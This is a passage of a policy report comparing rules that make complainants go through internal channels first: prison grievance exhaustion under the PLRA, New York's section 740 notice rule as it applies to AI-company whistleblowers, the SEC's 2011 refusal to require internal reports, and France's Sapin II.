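Many procedures are slow even when officials keep to their own timetable. Schlanger's students surveyed the grievance policies of all fifty states in 2014. Policies that capped the total time allowed 90 to 120 days, and those that set limits for each step allowed up to 100 days for a single step. Schlanger and Ginsberg found in court records that officials often overrun these limits. In one South Carolina case, a reply due in 70 days took 150. In another, the court held that decisions arriving five to nine months late were not late enough to excuse a prisoner from waiting.

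The Marshall Project's *‘Rejected’* (2026) uses court and medical records to show how the grievance process prolonged Terri McGuire Mollica's wait for surgery. A prison doctor in Alabama found a small growth on her uterus in 2016. According to her lawsuit, a simple operation could have removed it, but nobody scheduled one, and two years later it was the size of a grapefruit. She filed a grievance in December 2019. The warden took six months to answer and the regional office another six, although the regulation allows them 40 and 60 days with extensions. The central office never replied. A judge then dismissed her suit because the prison system had no record of her final appeal. An appeals court revived it in August 2025, and in June 2026 she was still waiting for surgery. The grievance process did not cause the first three years of delay, but it failed to get her the surgery and kept her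 from a judge who might have ended the delay.

When officials fail to reply, the rules allow a prisoner to move up a level. This lets the prisoner reach court sooner but does nothing about the medical problem in the meantime.

Emergency procedures are supposed to cover cases that can't wait. Most state policies that set a deadline for emergency grievances require an answer within 24 to 72 hours. Schlanger and Ginsberg found court decisions recording waits from sixteen days to more than two months. The prisoner who waited sixteen days had said his cellmate was an imminent danger to him.

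The Covid-19 pandemic tested these procedures everywhere at once. John Dailey, a podiatrist serving just over two years for Medicare fraud, had a heart defect and terminal lymphoma. In May 2020 he joined a suit over the spread of the virus in his federal prison in North Carolina. The court refused emergency relief on several technical grounds, and his lawyers withdrew the case so that the prisoners could finish the grievance process, which Dailey had begun months earlier. He died of Covid within days, and the others needed more than two further months to finish. Nobody can know whether a faster procedure would have saved him, but it would have produced a decision before he died. Federal courts can issue emergency orders quickly, but under the PLRA a prisoner cannot ask for one until the grievance process is over.

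### Who loses on procedure

Goto (2025), in *Real Laws from Imagined Facts*, argues that a prisoner's ability to complete a grievance procedure has little to do with the merit of the complaint, and that prisoners with the worst injuries often find it hardest. One of her examples is Christopher Pavey, a left-handed prisoner who alleged that guards had broken his left arm and said he could not fill in the form. Schlanger and Shay cite a Texas prisoner who lost his claim even though he was in hospital and medically unable to file throughout the filing period.

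Other prisoners don't know that the procedure covers their complaints. A South Carolina prisoner who alleged that other inmates had repeatedly raped him filed his grievance too late because, he said, he "didn't think rape was a grievable issue", and the court dismissed his suit.

Literacy is an obvious difficulty, and the U.S. Supreme Court has been inconsistent about it. In 1996, when Arizona prisoners asked for better law libraries, the Court described prisoners as "mostly uneducated and indeed largely illiterate" and declined to order the improvements. Ten years later, in *Woodford*, it thought most prisoners could manage a grievance form. Goto notes that the three men who sued Thomas Perttu in Michigan brought about forty-five claims between them and had not properly exhausted any. One of the men, Kyle Richards, lost a claim because he sued before receiving a reply to his final appeal,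 though the prison's policy was ambiguous about whether he had to wait for one. Goto considers Michigan's procedure easier to use than most.

Federal data suggest a similar pattern for mental illness. *In federal prisons, the grievance system is designed to reject nearly all* (Nam-Sonenstein, 2026) covers the outcomes of 65,712 medical grievances from 2014 to 2024. Officials rejected 40% of grievances about mental health care as improperly filed, compared with 26% of those about dental care. This may be because people with a mental illness find the rules harder to follow, but the records describe the subject of each complaint, not the condition of the person who wrote it.

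Minors face the same exhaustion rule as adults, though they had brought few of the lawsuits the Act was meant to reduce. A 1998 survey of the law found fewer than a dozen reported opinions on conditions in juvenile detention centres. Parents usually act for children in trouble, but courts have held that a parent's efforts do not satisfy the Act. The Indiana boy lost on this ground despite his mother's complaints. The Justice Department later called the grievance system he had not used "dysfunctional" and said it contributed to the danger.

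Prisoners can lose their claims over very small mistakes. Schlanger and Ginsberg found a Florida case in which the prisoner had written legibly but slightly below a line on the form, and a West Virginia case in which the prisoner had mailed several grievances in one envelope. People who work with federal prisoners told The Marshall Project about a woman whose report of sexual abuse was rejected because she had misspelled her abuser's surname, and a man whose request for translation services was rejected because he wrote it in Spanish. The Bureau of Prisons denied that it rejects complaints solely for a misspelled name, too many pages or the use of pencil.

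Some evidence suggests that prisons have at least written rules that make mistakes more likely, though Alito had called it speculative that they would write rules to trap people. In July 2002 a federal appeals court allowed an Illinois prisoner's suit to proceed because the state's grievance rules did not say how much detail a complaint needed. Schlanger and Shay report that within six months Illinois proposed a rule requiring the name of every person involved. Goto describes how Arkansas began to require specific details in the first grievance and, at the same time, stopped prisoners from attaching extra pages. Officials may have had administrative reasons for such changes, since detailed complaints are easier to investigate and short ones are quicker to read.

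The Act also gives prisons a reason to reject grievances over filing mistakes. Appeals courts have consistently held that if officials decide a defective grievance on its merits, the prisoner has exhausted it and can sue. A warden who returns a late form about a beating unread therefore keeps a complete defence to the lawsuit, but gives it up by excusing the lateness to investigate.

### Fear and missing paperwork

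Many prisoners file grievances despite the risk of reprisal. Kitty Calavita and Valerie Jenness interviewed 120 men in three California prisons for *Appealing to Justice* (2015) and found that most had filed at least one. In the federal system, prisoners filed nearly a million cases between 2000 and May 2024. But these totals combine complaints about meals or laundry with complaints about violence, and a prisoner probably risks much more by accusing a guard than by asking for a second blanket.

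Some grievance systems increase that risk. Schlanger and Shay note that prisoners often have to get the form from, or hand it to, the officer they are complaining about. They cite a prisoner who alleged that five guards had beaten him and who feared he would be "killed or shipped out" if he filed. The court did not excuse him from exhausting the grievance process. Ten years later, *Ross* recognised that intimidation can make a grievance process unavailable, so a prisoner today has a better argument if he can prove what happened.

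During the pandemic, at least one group of prisoners could prove that the grievance procedure was unavailable to them. Officers had refused to give some of them grievance forms, had threatened to move people who complained into areas with Covid-19, and had done so at least once. The court let the suit continue. In Oregon, officials openly declined to accept grievances about their emergency measures and took only 14 of 216 complaints related to Covid-19. The court in that case also held that the procedure was unavailable.

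Proof is harder when the two sides dispute whether a document arrived. Mollica had sent her last appeal by certified mail, and volunteer lawyers used the records to show that officials had failed to log it. The Marshall Project compares her with a federal prisoner whose cellmate stabbed him and left him blind in one eye. He said he had put his final appeal in the prison mail in a stamped envelope, but the Bureau said it never received the appeal, and he lost.

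Counts of dismissals for failure to exhaust leave out claims that were never filed because a lawyer advised that a suit would be pointless. Ira Goldberg, a 72-year-old burglar with severe lung disease, was in a New York prison when the pandemic began. His lawyers decided against a federal civil rights suit because of the PLRA's exhaustion rule and its limits on court orders to release prisoners. They filed a petition in state court instead, but the court dismissed it as the wrong type of case, and Goldberg died on a ventilator in January 2021 while his appeal was pending.

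### What grievances fix

How much these problems matter depends on how often the internal procedure fixes what prisoners complain about. The Bureau of Prisons set up a grievance system with two levels of review in 1974, partly to reduce lawsuits and partly because officials had come to think, around the time of the Attica uprising, that answering complaints would prevent riots. In a four-month trial at three prisons, officials granted more than a third of the complaints.

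The Marshall Project, working with NPR, found in data released by the Bureau of Prisons that officials granted just under 7% of grievances in 2000 and less than 2% in 2023. Of the grievances decided in 2023, officials rejected almost half on procedural grounds, denied only a quarter on the merits, and closed another 29% for other reasons, often with a reply marked "for informational purposes only". Robert Ruff, who uses a walker, received such a reply when he asked for a way to reach a recreation yard at the top of a steep flight of stairs. The warden told him he could still use the chapel and the arts and crafts room.

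The figures for medical complaints are similar. Officials formally granted 940 of 65,712, or 1.4%. Nam-Sonenstein reports that 98% were rejected, but that figure combines the 32% that officials turned away as improperly filed, the 14% they refused on the merits and the 51% they labeled "closed other". Nam-Sonenstein treats that label as an administrative closure on appeal. The Bureau told The Marshall Project that it uses the label for cases needing no corrective action, so some of those prisoners may have received an answer or even the treatment they wanted.

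Among the medical cases that officials plainly granted or refused on the merits, they granted about 9%. They granted 15% of disputes over the fee that prisoners pay for a medical visit, 13% of complaints about delayed care and 5% of complaints about care that the prisoner considered inadequate. It may be easier for an institution to refund a fee or move an appointment than to accept that its staff treated someone badly.

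State systems appear to do better, though they define success differently. In 2023 California granted roughly 15% of grievances and appeals. Georgia reported granting, partly granting or resolving nearly 13%, and Texas resolved just over 4% in the prisoner's favour. Trivial complaints therefore don't make a low federal rate inevitable, unless federal prisoners' complaints are much more trivial than those of Californian prisoners.

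Federal prisoners have filed roughly 40,000 grievances a year on average, so even a 2% grant rate would mean about 800 successes. According to U.S. Courts, prisoners brought 1,187 suits over conditions and civil rights against federal defendants in the 2023 fiscal year, and most such suits fail. On these rough numbers, more federal prisoners get something from the grievance system than from the courts, and they get it more quickly, though many of the grants presumably concern matters nobody would have sued over. This is the best argument for keeping an internal procedure, but it does not show that prisoners should lose the right to sue for failing to follow it correctly.

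### The exception for sexual abuse

The federal government has accepted part of this criticism for complaints of sexual abuse. In 2012 the Justice Department issued national standards under the Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003. The standards bind federal prisons, and states that do not comply can lose some federal grant money.

Under the standard on grievances, a prison may not set a deadline for filing a grievance about sexual abuse. It may not require the prisoner to try to settle the matter informally with staff or to submit the complaint to the person accused. Relatives, lawyers and other prisoners may help file it. The prison must reach a final decision within 90 days, which it can extend by up to 70 days. If the prisoner faces a substantial risk of imminent sexual abuse, the prison must give an initial response within 48 hours and a final decision within five days. A companion standard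 for juvenile facilities lets a parent file and appeal for a child, even without the child's agreement.

These provisions address, almost point by point, the failures that Schlanger and Shay had described five years earlier. But they leave the exhaustion requirement in place, and they apply only to sexual abuse. A prisoner beaten by a guard may be just as afraid of the guard and just as slow to come forward, but he has to meet the ordinary deadline.

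Schlanger and Shay would amend the Act so that any prisoner could sue after presenting the claim to prison officials, even without having followed every rule of the grievance procedure. Officials would still get the first chance to correct a mistake, but they could no longer use the defence that the prisoner had filled in the wrong form. Schlanger and Ginsberg propose that Congress drop the exhaustion requirement in emergencies.

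Congress has so far chosen to add a channel for complaints outside the prison rather than change the exhaustion rule. The Federal Prison Oversight Act of 2024 provides for an independent ombudsman to take complaints directly from federal prisoners and their families. By June 2026, Congress had told the Justice Department to start planning the office but had not funded its opening.

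## New York's rule that employees notify the employer first

Since 1984, New York has had a rule that whistleblowers in private companies notify their employer first. An employee who goes to a regulator without first telling a supervisor can lose the law's protection against retaliation. The rule is much milder than the prison rule because it has no forms, appeals or filing deadlines, but it covers reports to the authorities, which the PLRA does not restrict.

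Employees need that protection because New York presumes that anyone without a fixed-term contract works at will. An employer may dismiss such a person for any reason or none, as the New York Appellate Division explained in *Villarin v Rabbi Haskel Lookstein School* (2012). The state made exceptions for whistleblowers in the 1980s. The exception that covers private employers is section 740 of the Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (New York State Senate).

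### Notice, a chance to correct, and five exceptions

Section 740 forbids employers to punish an employee for reporting a practice, or threatening to report it, to a supervisor or a "public body". It also protects employees who give information to a public body investigating the practice, who object to the practice, or who refuse to take part in it. The notice rule, in subdivision 3, applies only to reports to a public body. An engineer who complains to her manager, refuses to work on a release or answers an investigator's questions does not have to notify anyone first.

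An employee who wants protection for a report to a public body must first make a "good faith effort" to bring the practice to a supervisor's attention. A supervisor is anyone in the organisation who directs the employee's work, or a manager with the authority to correct the problem. The law doesn't require written notice. The employee must then give the employer "a reasonable opportunity to correct" the practice. The law sets no length for this notice-and-cure period, so the employee has to guess how long to wait.

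The law excuses the employee from notifying the employer in five situations. The examples below are hypothetical.

| When notice is unnecessary | What the employee has to show | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety | The danger exists | The company is about to release a model that gives effective help with biological weapons |
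| Telling the supervisor would lead to destruction of evidence or other concealment | A reasonable belief | A manager has told staff to delete bad test results |
| The practice could endanger the welfare of a minor | A reasonable expectation | A chatbot encourages children to hurt themselves |
| Telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to anyone | A reasonable belief | A manager has threatened a colleague with violence |
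| The supervisor already knows and will not correct the practice | A reasonable belief | A manager has seen the test results and approved the release anyway |

An employee who is wrong about concealment, physical harm or the supervisor's intentions keeps the law's protection if the belief was reasonable. The exception for imminent danger does not mention reasonable belief, so a court could read it to require a real danger, which would leave a sincere but mistaken researcher unprotected. AI safety staff would probably rely on this exception most, and they and their managers often disagree about whether a danger is real and imminent. A researcher who thinks a model will be dangerous when the company releases it in six months would have trouble calling the danger imminent.

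The exception for a supervisor who already knows about the problem resembles part of the PLRA's availability exception, which excuses a prisoner from using a procedure that offers no real chance of relief. But an employee who has found a new problem still has to report it to the supervisor first, even if the employee is sure the supervisor will ignore it.

### The change in January 2022

None of the five exceptions existed before January 26, 2022. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the labor law, in relation to retaliatory actions* (2021), shows the old wording beside the new. Employees previously had to bring the violation to a supervisor's attention, but now they only have to make a good-faith effort to do so. Torain, Blum and Robinson called this "watering down" the requirement in *New York Enhances Protections for Whistleblowers*, a briefing on the new law's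 risks for employers.

The amendment also widened what employees could report. The old law protected them only if the employer had actually broken a law and the violation endangered public health or safety, or amounted to health care fraud. The plaintiff in *Bordell v General Electric Co* (1996) found that employees might have been exposed to enough radiation to require a report to the federal Department of Energy. He told his supervisors and, dissatisfied with their response, went to the department himself. General Electric suspended him three weeks later and fired him eight days after that. He had told the company first, as the law required, but the New York Court of Appeals ruled against him because he had shown only that he reasonably believed there might have been a violation, without proving that one occurred.

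Today an employee needs only a reasonable belief that what they report is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), a decision of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, summarises two reasons the legislature's papers gave for the change. Courts had been demanding proof of an actual violation, and the old law did not protect people who reported offences such as tax evasion or sexual harassment that did not threaten public health. Senator Jessica Ramos, the bill's lead sponsor, had given another reason in the New York State Senate's *Senator Jessica Ramos Passes Bill Expanding Whistleblower Protections to Workers in New York* (2020), a statement on an earlier version. She said essential workers were losing their jobs during the pandemic for revealing that employers did not supply enough protective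 equipment.

Ramos described the 2021 law as giving private-sector workers the same protections as public employees, according to Vote Smart's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Protecting Employees From Retaliation*. But the private-sector law remained stricter about notice, because New York had repealed its notice rule for public employees in December 2015, as Kehl reported in the *New York Labor and Employment Law Report*. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025), a bill introduced that April, would keep the notice rule for private companies and restore one for public employees, with exceptions.

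### Notice in court

Even under the old wording, courts sometimes accepted informal complaints as notice. In *Knighton v Municipal Credit Union* (2009), a New York Supreme Court case, a credit analyst named Dolores Knighton had complained to her supervisor several times about two co-workers and asked him to move her desk away from them. He told her to complain less and be more of a "team player". After one of the women charged at her with a raised fist, Knighton complained to him again and to a personnel executive, then called the federal workplace safety agency. The judge held that her earlier complaints satisfied the notice rule. Her claim over her dismissal still failed, because the credit union showed that it had grounds to fire her for absence and lateness.

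John Tipaldo at first lost his case because of the notice requirement in the old rule for public employees. The New York Court of Appeals describes the case in *Tipaldo v Lynn* (2015). In 1996 Tipaldo was an acting assistant commissioner in New York City's transportation department. He came to believe that the commissioner and his deputy had bought $6,000 worth of street signs from an acquaintance of the commissioner, asked for public bids only afterwards, and backdated a memo to say that the purchase was urgent. Tipaldo told his immediate supervisors and, one or two business days later, the department's inspector general. His superiors then took projects away from him and demoted him.

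Tipaldo sued in 1997. The law required a public employee to inform the "appointing authority", the officials with the power to make appointments, before taking a complaint elsewhere. For Tipaldo, these were the two men he was accusing. In 2006 the trial judge dismissed his case because he had not told them, although the inspector general had found that he suffered retaliation. City rules also required him to report misconduct to the inspector general without delay or risk being fired, so he could not easily have obeyed both the law and the rules.

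An appeals court reinstated the case in 2008, and the New York Court of Appeals agreed in 2015. It said the notice rule exists to give an employer the chance to stop a violation, and that strict compliance would not serve this purpose when the employee would have to notify the alleged wrongdoer. Tipaldo won $388,243 in back pay and $274,478 in interest, eighteen years after he sued. The state repealed the rule two months later.

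That rule was stricter than section 740 is now, because employees had to notify a specific recipient and the only exception was for imminent danger. Colorado state employees must also make a good-faith effort to pass on information before disclosing it, but they can give it to a supervisor, the appointing authority or a member of the state legislature, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Colorado State Employee Protection Act, C.R.S. §§ 24-50.5-101-08* (2016). Under a similar rule, Tipaldo could have told a legislator first.

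Courts have given employees little guidance on the new wording of section 740. In June 2025, the judge in *Cueto* noted that no New York state court had yet analysed the amended statute, though several federal trial courts had. Cueto complained only within her company, so her case did not test the notice rule. An employee who relies on one of the five exceptions, or who waits a week and then calls a regulator, may learn whether that was enough only after losing the job and going to court. Justice Harlan had the same worry about union members in *Marine Workers*.

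### What AI staff in New York could report

Section 740 covers employees, former employees and individual contractors who have no employees of their own. It applies to any private employer with at least one employee, so it binds small AI start-ups as well as frontier developers. Unpaid testers probably fall outside it, because the definition of an employee requires wages or other remuneration. Staffing agency workers may not be protected when they report an AI developer's practices, because the law protects reports about a practice "of the employer" and the developer may not be their employer.

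The protection for reports of danger matters most for AI staff, since a company can create a serious risk without breaking any law. LawAI's hypothetical employee, whose tests showed that a model gave effective help with biological weapons, could rely on this protection. But courts can reject a claim if the danger is too speculative. Nicole Cueto complained in January 2024 that her manager was coming to work with a persistent cough, and her employer fired her about two weeks later. The New York Supreme Court dismissed her claim on that ground. It said her case differed from one early in the pandemic, before vaccines, in which an appeals court had accepted that letting an unmasked visitor into the workplace was a substantial danger.

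By the same reasoning, an AI researcher with test results from a particular model has a much better claim than one who thinks the company is generally moving too fast. The court in *Cueto* also held that company policies and public health guidelines are not a "law, rule or regulation". An employee who reports that a developer has broken its own safety policy would therefore have to show a specific danger, or point to a law that makes the policy binding.

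Section 740's long list of public bodies includes Congress, state legislatures, courts, regulators, police and prosecutors, along with their committees and offices. All of them are American, so a report to the European Commission or the UK's AI Security Institute is probably unprotected. The list also omits the press, so the law does not protect disclosure to a journalist, even if the employee has told both the company and a regulator and neither has acted.

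An employee who qualifies has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. A court can order the employer to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages, benefits and legal fees. It can also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and punitive damages for wilful violations. The ban on retaliation also covers threats to report an employee to the immigration authorities. That helps staff on work visas, although reinstatement may come too late to save the visa.

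### An invitation to report anonymously

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices to her office (FingerLakes1.com, 2026, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*). They can do so through an online portal without giving their names. The office wants information about how companies develop AI products, including possible violations of state or federal law. From January 1, 2027, it will be able to sue large developers that break the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which requires them to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly. In November the office set up a unit for AI safety enforcement (James, 2026, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*).

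FingerLakes1.com's account does not mention the notice rule, so a worker who acts on the news alone could easily miss it. However, employers must display the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, which reproduces the rule in full.

The notice rule also makes it harder to report anonymously. A company cannot punish a tipster it cannot identify. But if the employee first raises the problem with a supervisor, as section 740 requires, and the attorney general's office asks about it a month later, the company will have a good idea of who called. If the employee skips the supervisor to stay anonymous and the company finds out anyway, section 740 may offer no protection. The employee would have to fit one of the exceptions or rely on another law, which section 740 leaves intact. Once the office is investigating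 a company, employees can give it information without notifying anyone. But the alert named no company or investigation, so a first tip probably would not count as information given to an investigation.

### The argument over notice and cure

Employers value the rule because it gives them a chance to fix a problem before the government is involved. The Business Council of New York State, in a memo against an earlier version of the reform, called notice "one of the few employer protections in the law". It argued that requiring employees to actually tell a supervisor is a clear standard, while requiring a "good faith effort" is a "fuzzy, unclear" one. In another memo, *Expands Whistleblower Protections*, it opposed waiving notice where an employer had failed to post information about the law. The 2021 act left that waiver out, so an employer that never posts the information can still use the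 employee's failure to give notice as a defence.

The Council is right that vague standards cause trouble, including for employees. But the trial judge who dismissed Tipaldo's case applied a clear standard, and Tipaldo lost because he had not reported two officials to those same officials. The looser wording allowed the higher courts to correct this.

Advocates for workers worry more about the people who never come forward. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that few workers can afford to risk their livelihoods, and that the patchwork of state laws is often a poor fit for AI staff. A JD Supra guide to the amended New York law calls it one of the strongest in the country but describes notice and cure as "a significant limitation".

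The employers' best argument is that managers can often fix a problem faster than the state can. That is a good reason to tell managers promptly, but not to tell them before the state. If an employee told a manager and the attorney general on the same morning, the company could still halt a release that afternoon. It would lose only the chance to deal with the matter before the state knew. Under section 740, however, the employee would probably lose protection for the report to the state.

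## The US securities regulator's refusal to require internal reports first

New York generally protects a report to the authorities only if the employee has first tried to tell the employer. In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the sale of shares and other investments, considered and rejected a similar condition for its whistleblower awards. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a financial reform law, requires the SEC to pay awards of 10% to 30% of what it collects to people whose original information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The Act also forbids employers to retaliate against people who inform the SEC.

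Many companies feared that employees would skip internal channels to collect an award. They asked the SEC to pay only those who reported internally before or at the same time as going to the SEC. Someone who broke that rule would have lost the award but kept the Act's protection. Some business groups went further and wanted companies to be free to discipline employees who ignored internal reporting procedures.

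### The companies' case

The SEC (2011) set out the arguments in the release adopting its final rules. It had received more than 240 comment letters and about 1,300 form letters on its draft, and the writers were sharply divided over internal reporting.

Companies had already built systems for receiving complaints, partly because the law required it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made listed companies set up procedures for employees to complain about accounting to a committee of the board, anonymously if they wished. A coalition including Allstate, AT&T, FedEx and Verizon warned that the awards would undermine such systems. A group led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce predicted that employees would face "an irresistible temptation to go to the SEC with their report".

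The companies also argued that a firm that hears of misconduct early can stop it and report itself. Its compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law, could deal with conduct that is not yet a violation, or explain to employees who have misread the law why nothing is wrong. The companies said the SEC would therefore receive fewer and better tips. Justice Alito had made much the same argument about prison grievances in *Woodford*.

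However, the Chamber's group had predicted that the temptation would be irresistible unless the SEC either restricted external reports or offered "a significant incentive" to report internally. The SEC chose to offer the incentive.

### Why the SEC refused

The commissioners adopted the rules by three votes to two, according to JD Supra. The majority's first reason was its belief that a significant number of people would report to the SEC alone for an award, but would tell nobody if they also had to tell the company, because they might fear retaliation or harassment. Neither the SEC nor the company would then learn of the problem, and investors would go on losing money. The SEC had no count of such people and relied on its own reasoning about incentives and on letters from people who work with whistleblowers, some of them lawyers with an interest in the outcome.

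An internal report can also reveal who made it. The SEC pointed out that even a good anonymous procedure fails to hide someone's identity if only a few people had access to the information. This problem would be common at an AI developer, where a hotline report about an unpublished test would point to the few researchers who ran it. The risk of being identified is also a reason to reject the milder version of the companies' request, under which an employee could have told the company and the SEC on the same day.

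Some of the SEC's reasons concerned its own work. A company that learns of a complaint first may destroy documents or pressure witnesses. If its internal process is ineffective, requiring employees to use it first only delays the SEC while the losses grow. The SEC also thought a requirement would conflict with the Act's purpose of lowering barriers to reporting. Senator Charles Grassley had written that the requirement would be "at odds with the law Congress wrote".

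The SEC expected companies to improve their internal channels if employees could bypass them. Employees with that choice will report internally only if they trust the company to take them seriously and not punish them, so a company that wants to hear first has to earn their trust. The PLRA puts much less pressure on prisons to improve their grievance processes, because prisoners must use them before they can sue.

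Although the SEC refused to require internal reports first, it expected its staff, in suitable cases, to describe the allegations to the company and let it investigate and report back. Before doing so, the staff could consider what the misconduct was, how senior the people involved were and how well the company's compliance programme worked. A company can therefore still get a chance to correct its mistakes after an external report, but only if an official decides that this is safe. The arrangement needs an agency with enough staff to make that judgement. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips in a single year, some 12,000 of them from two individuals.

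### Rewards for reporting inside

The SEC gave employees several financial reasons to use internal channels. Taking part in a company's reporting system can raise the percentage of the collected money that an employee is awarded, and interfering with the system can lower it. If the SEC collects $10 million, the award can range from $1 million to $3 million.

An employee can also get credit for what the company finds. Suppose a clerk reports one suspicious invoice to the compliance department, and the company investigates, discovers a much larger fraud and tells the SEC. The SEC treats the clerk as the source of everything the company handed over, even if the invoice alone would not have earned an award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a whistleblower received more than $37 million after persistent internal reports led the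 employer to investigate and report itself.

The third incentive reduces the risk that an employee who reports internally first will lose out to a colleague who goes straight to the SEC. Awards favour the first person to reach the SEC, so the SEC treats an employee's information as received on the date of her internal report if she reaches the SEC within 120 days. If one employee reports a fraud to the compliance department on March 1 and a colleague tells the SEC on April 1, the first employee still counts as first if she reaches the SEC by June 29 and her information was specific and credible enough to start an investigation. The SEC had proposed 90 days. Some commenters said companies needed 180 days or more to investigate, but the SEC wanted information sooner.

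The 120-day window does not require employees to wait, so they can report internally and go to the SEC the next morning. The window preserves the employee's priority over later whistleblowers, whereas New York's notice-and-cure period gives the employer a chance to correct the problem. In the 2025 fiscal year, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably, and none for interference with an internal reporting system.

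The SEC does apply something close to an internal-first rule to one group, the directors, officers and others who receive reports of misconduct as part of their jobs. They can become eligible for an award by telling a supervisor or other responsible senior people and then waiting 120 days. If those people already know, the period starts when the would-be whistleblower receives the information. The SEC said companies should not treat this as a grace period for deciding what to do. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalents would be the people who run the safety hotline, rather than the researchers who call it.

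### How many reported inside anyway

The Chamber's prediction does not fit what is known about award recipients. About 85% of them had raised their concerns internally, according to the National Law Review's summary of the SEC's 2019 annual report. *Call on AI Companies* cites a somewhat lower figure, three-quarters. The SEC's reports for 2024 and 2025 give no figure.

These percentages can overstate how many award recipients reported internally. BCLP's *SEC Announces More than 20 Million in Whistleblower Awards*, a law firm's summary of an earlier report, gives a share of nearly 83%. That figure covers only current and former employees, and it includes people who had reported nothing themselves but understood that their supervisors or compliance staff already knew. About 62% of that year's recipients were insiders. If the insiders were all employees, only about half of all recipients had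 reported internally or believed that the company knew. The roughly 38% who were outsiders, such as investors or competitors, may have had no internal channel to use.

The figures also count only successful cases. The SEC paid 444 people between 2011 and September 2024, but it received thousands of tips every year. These data don't show how many of the other tipsters reported to their employers first.

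The figures also don't show that the SEC's incentives worked. An advocacy group sent the SEC a study of people who had sued under the False Claims Act, a law that rewards private citizens for exposing fraud against the government. Roughly 90% of them had reported internally first, with no incentive to do so. The SEC doubted that its own whistleblowers would do the same, because filing a fraud suit is much harder than filling in a tip form. The later percentages suggest that the two groups were fairly similar, so many of the award winners might have reported internally even without the incentives.

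### Busy hotlines and fewer lawsuits

The companies were right that internal channels can be valuable. Professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies in a working paper, which they described in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The reports included complaints about accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft. The professors compared how actively employees used each system with the company's later legal trouble.

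The table shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one with a busy hotline.

| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Internal Auditor, a trade magazine, reports that companies with more internal reports also had fewer and smaller government fines. The researchers, Stubben and Welch, think this is because reports let managers deal with problems before they grow. They also found no evidence that companies with more internal reports had more reports made to regulators.

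The study cannot show that the hotlines caused the difference. The companies that used them most were also more profitable, and those with weak governance used them less, so good management may explain why some companies had both more reports and fewer lawsuits. The professors measured how much employees used the hotlines but did not test a rule requiring them to. An AI developer could get more internal reports by making them compulsory, but that would not make its managers more willing to act on them.

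### When only an external report earns protection

The SEC assumed that employees could report internally without losing the Dodd-Frank Act's protection. The U.S. Supreme Court removed part of that protection in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Digital Realty, a property company, had fired an employee who reported alleged wrongdoing within the company but not to the SEC. He sued for retaliation under the Act and lost. All nine justices agreed that the Act's ban on retaliation does not cover someone who has not reported to the SEC (SCOTUSblog, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*). Justice Ginsburg acknowledged that this reading "shields fewer individuals from retaliation than the alternative" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Supreme Court, 9-0, Denies Bid to Expand Whistleblower Protections*, 2018), but she considered the text of the Act clear.

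Suppose an accountant tells the finance director that some figures are false, and the company fires her two days later. She has no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank unless she had already reported to the SEC. She may still have one under Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects both internal and external whistleblowers, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections*. To be protected by both laws, she has to contact the SEC before the company punishes her.

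The law firm Crowell & Moring also concluded, in *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018*, that the ruling encourages employees to go to the SEC before, or instead of, telling their supervisors. The SEC thought the ruling might partly explain that year's rise in tips. Although a company had won the case, the decision therefore worked against companies' wish to hear concerns first.

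In New York, an employee with a securities complaint may lose the protection of section 740 if she goes to the SEC without telling her supervisor, but she has no protection under Dodd-Frank if she tells only her supervisor. A law that protected both kinds of report equally would let her decide whom to tell first based on whom she trusts and how urgent the problem is.

### The ban on impeding reports

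A company could still try to require internal reports first by contract, but the SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids any action to impede communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, as the SEC told Senator Grassley. The SEC brought five cases under the rule in fiscal year 2023 and 11 in 2024.

The largest penalty, $18 million, went to J.P. Morgan Securities. The firm had made settlement agreements with hundreds of clients that let them answer questions from the SEC but not contact it on their own initiative. GQG Partners, an investment adviser, paid $500,000. Its nondisclosure agreements had barred 12 job candidates from voluntarily giving confidential information to government agencies without notifying the firm. Seven public companies paid a total of more than $3 million over agreements that, among other things, made employees give up their right to a whistleblower award. The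 smallest of those penalties was $19,500, which is unlikely to deter a large company.

The GQG case suggests that a company would also break the rule by ordering its staff to report internally before contacting the SEC. The rule applies to AI developers too, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. It would help an employee who believes that a developer misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who wants to warn another agency that the model is dangerous.

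## France's mandatory reporting ladder and the European rule that ended it

France adopted the kind of rule that the SEC refused. A December 2016 law known as Sapin II generally protected whistleblowers only if they reported first to their employer, then to an authority, and last to the public. Its main exception was for danger, and it was stricter than New York's section 740 in making no allowance for employees who feared their managers. France dropped the requirement in 2022 to comply with a European directive.

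### Employer, authority, public

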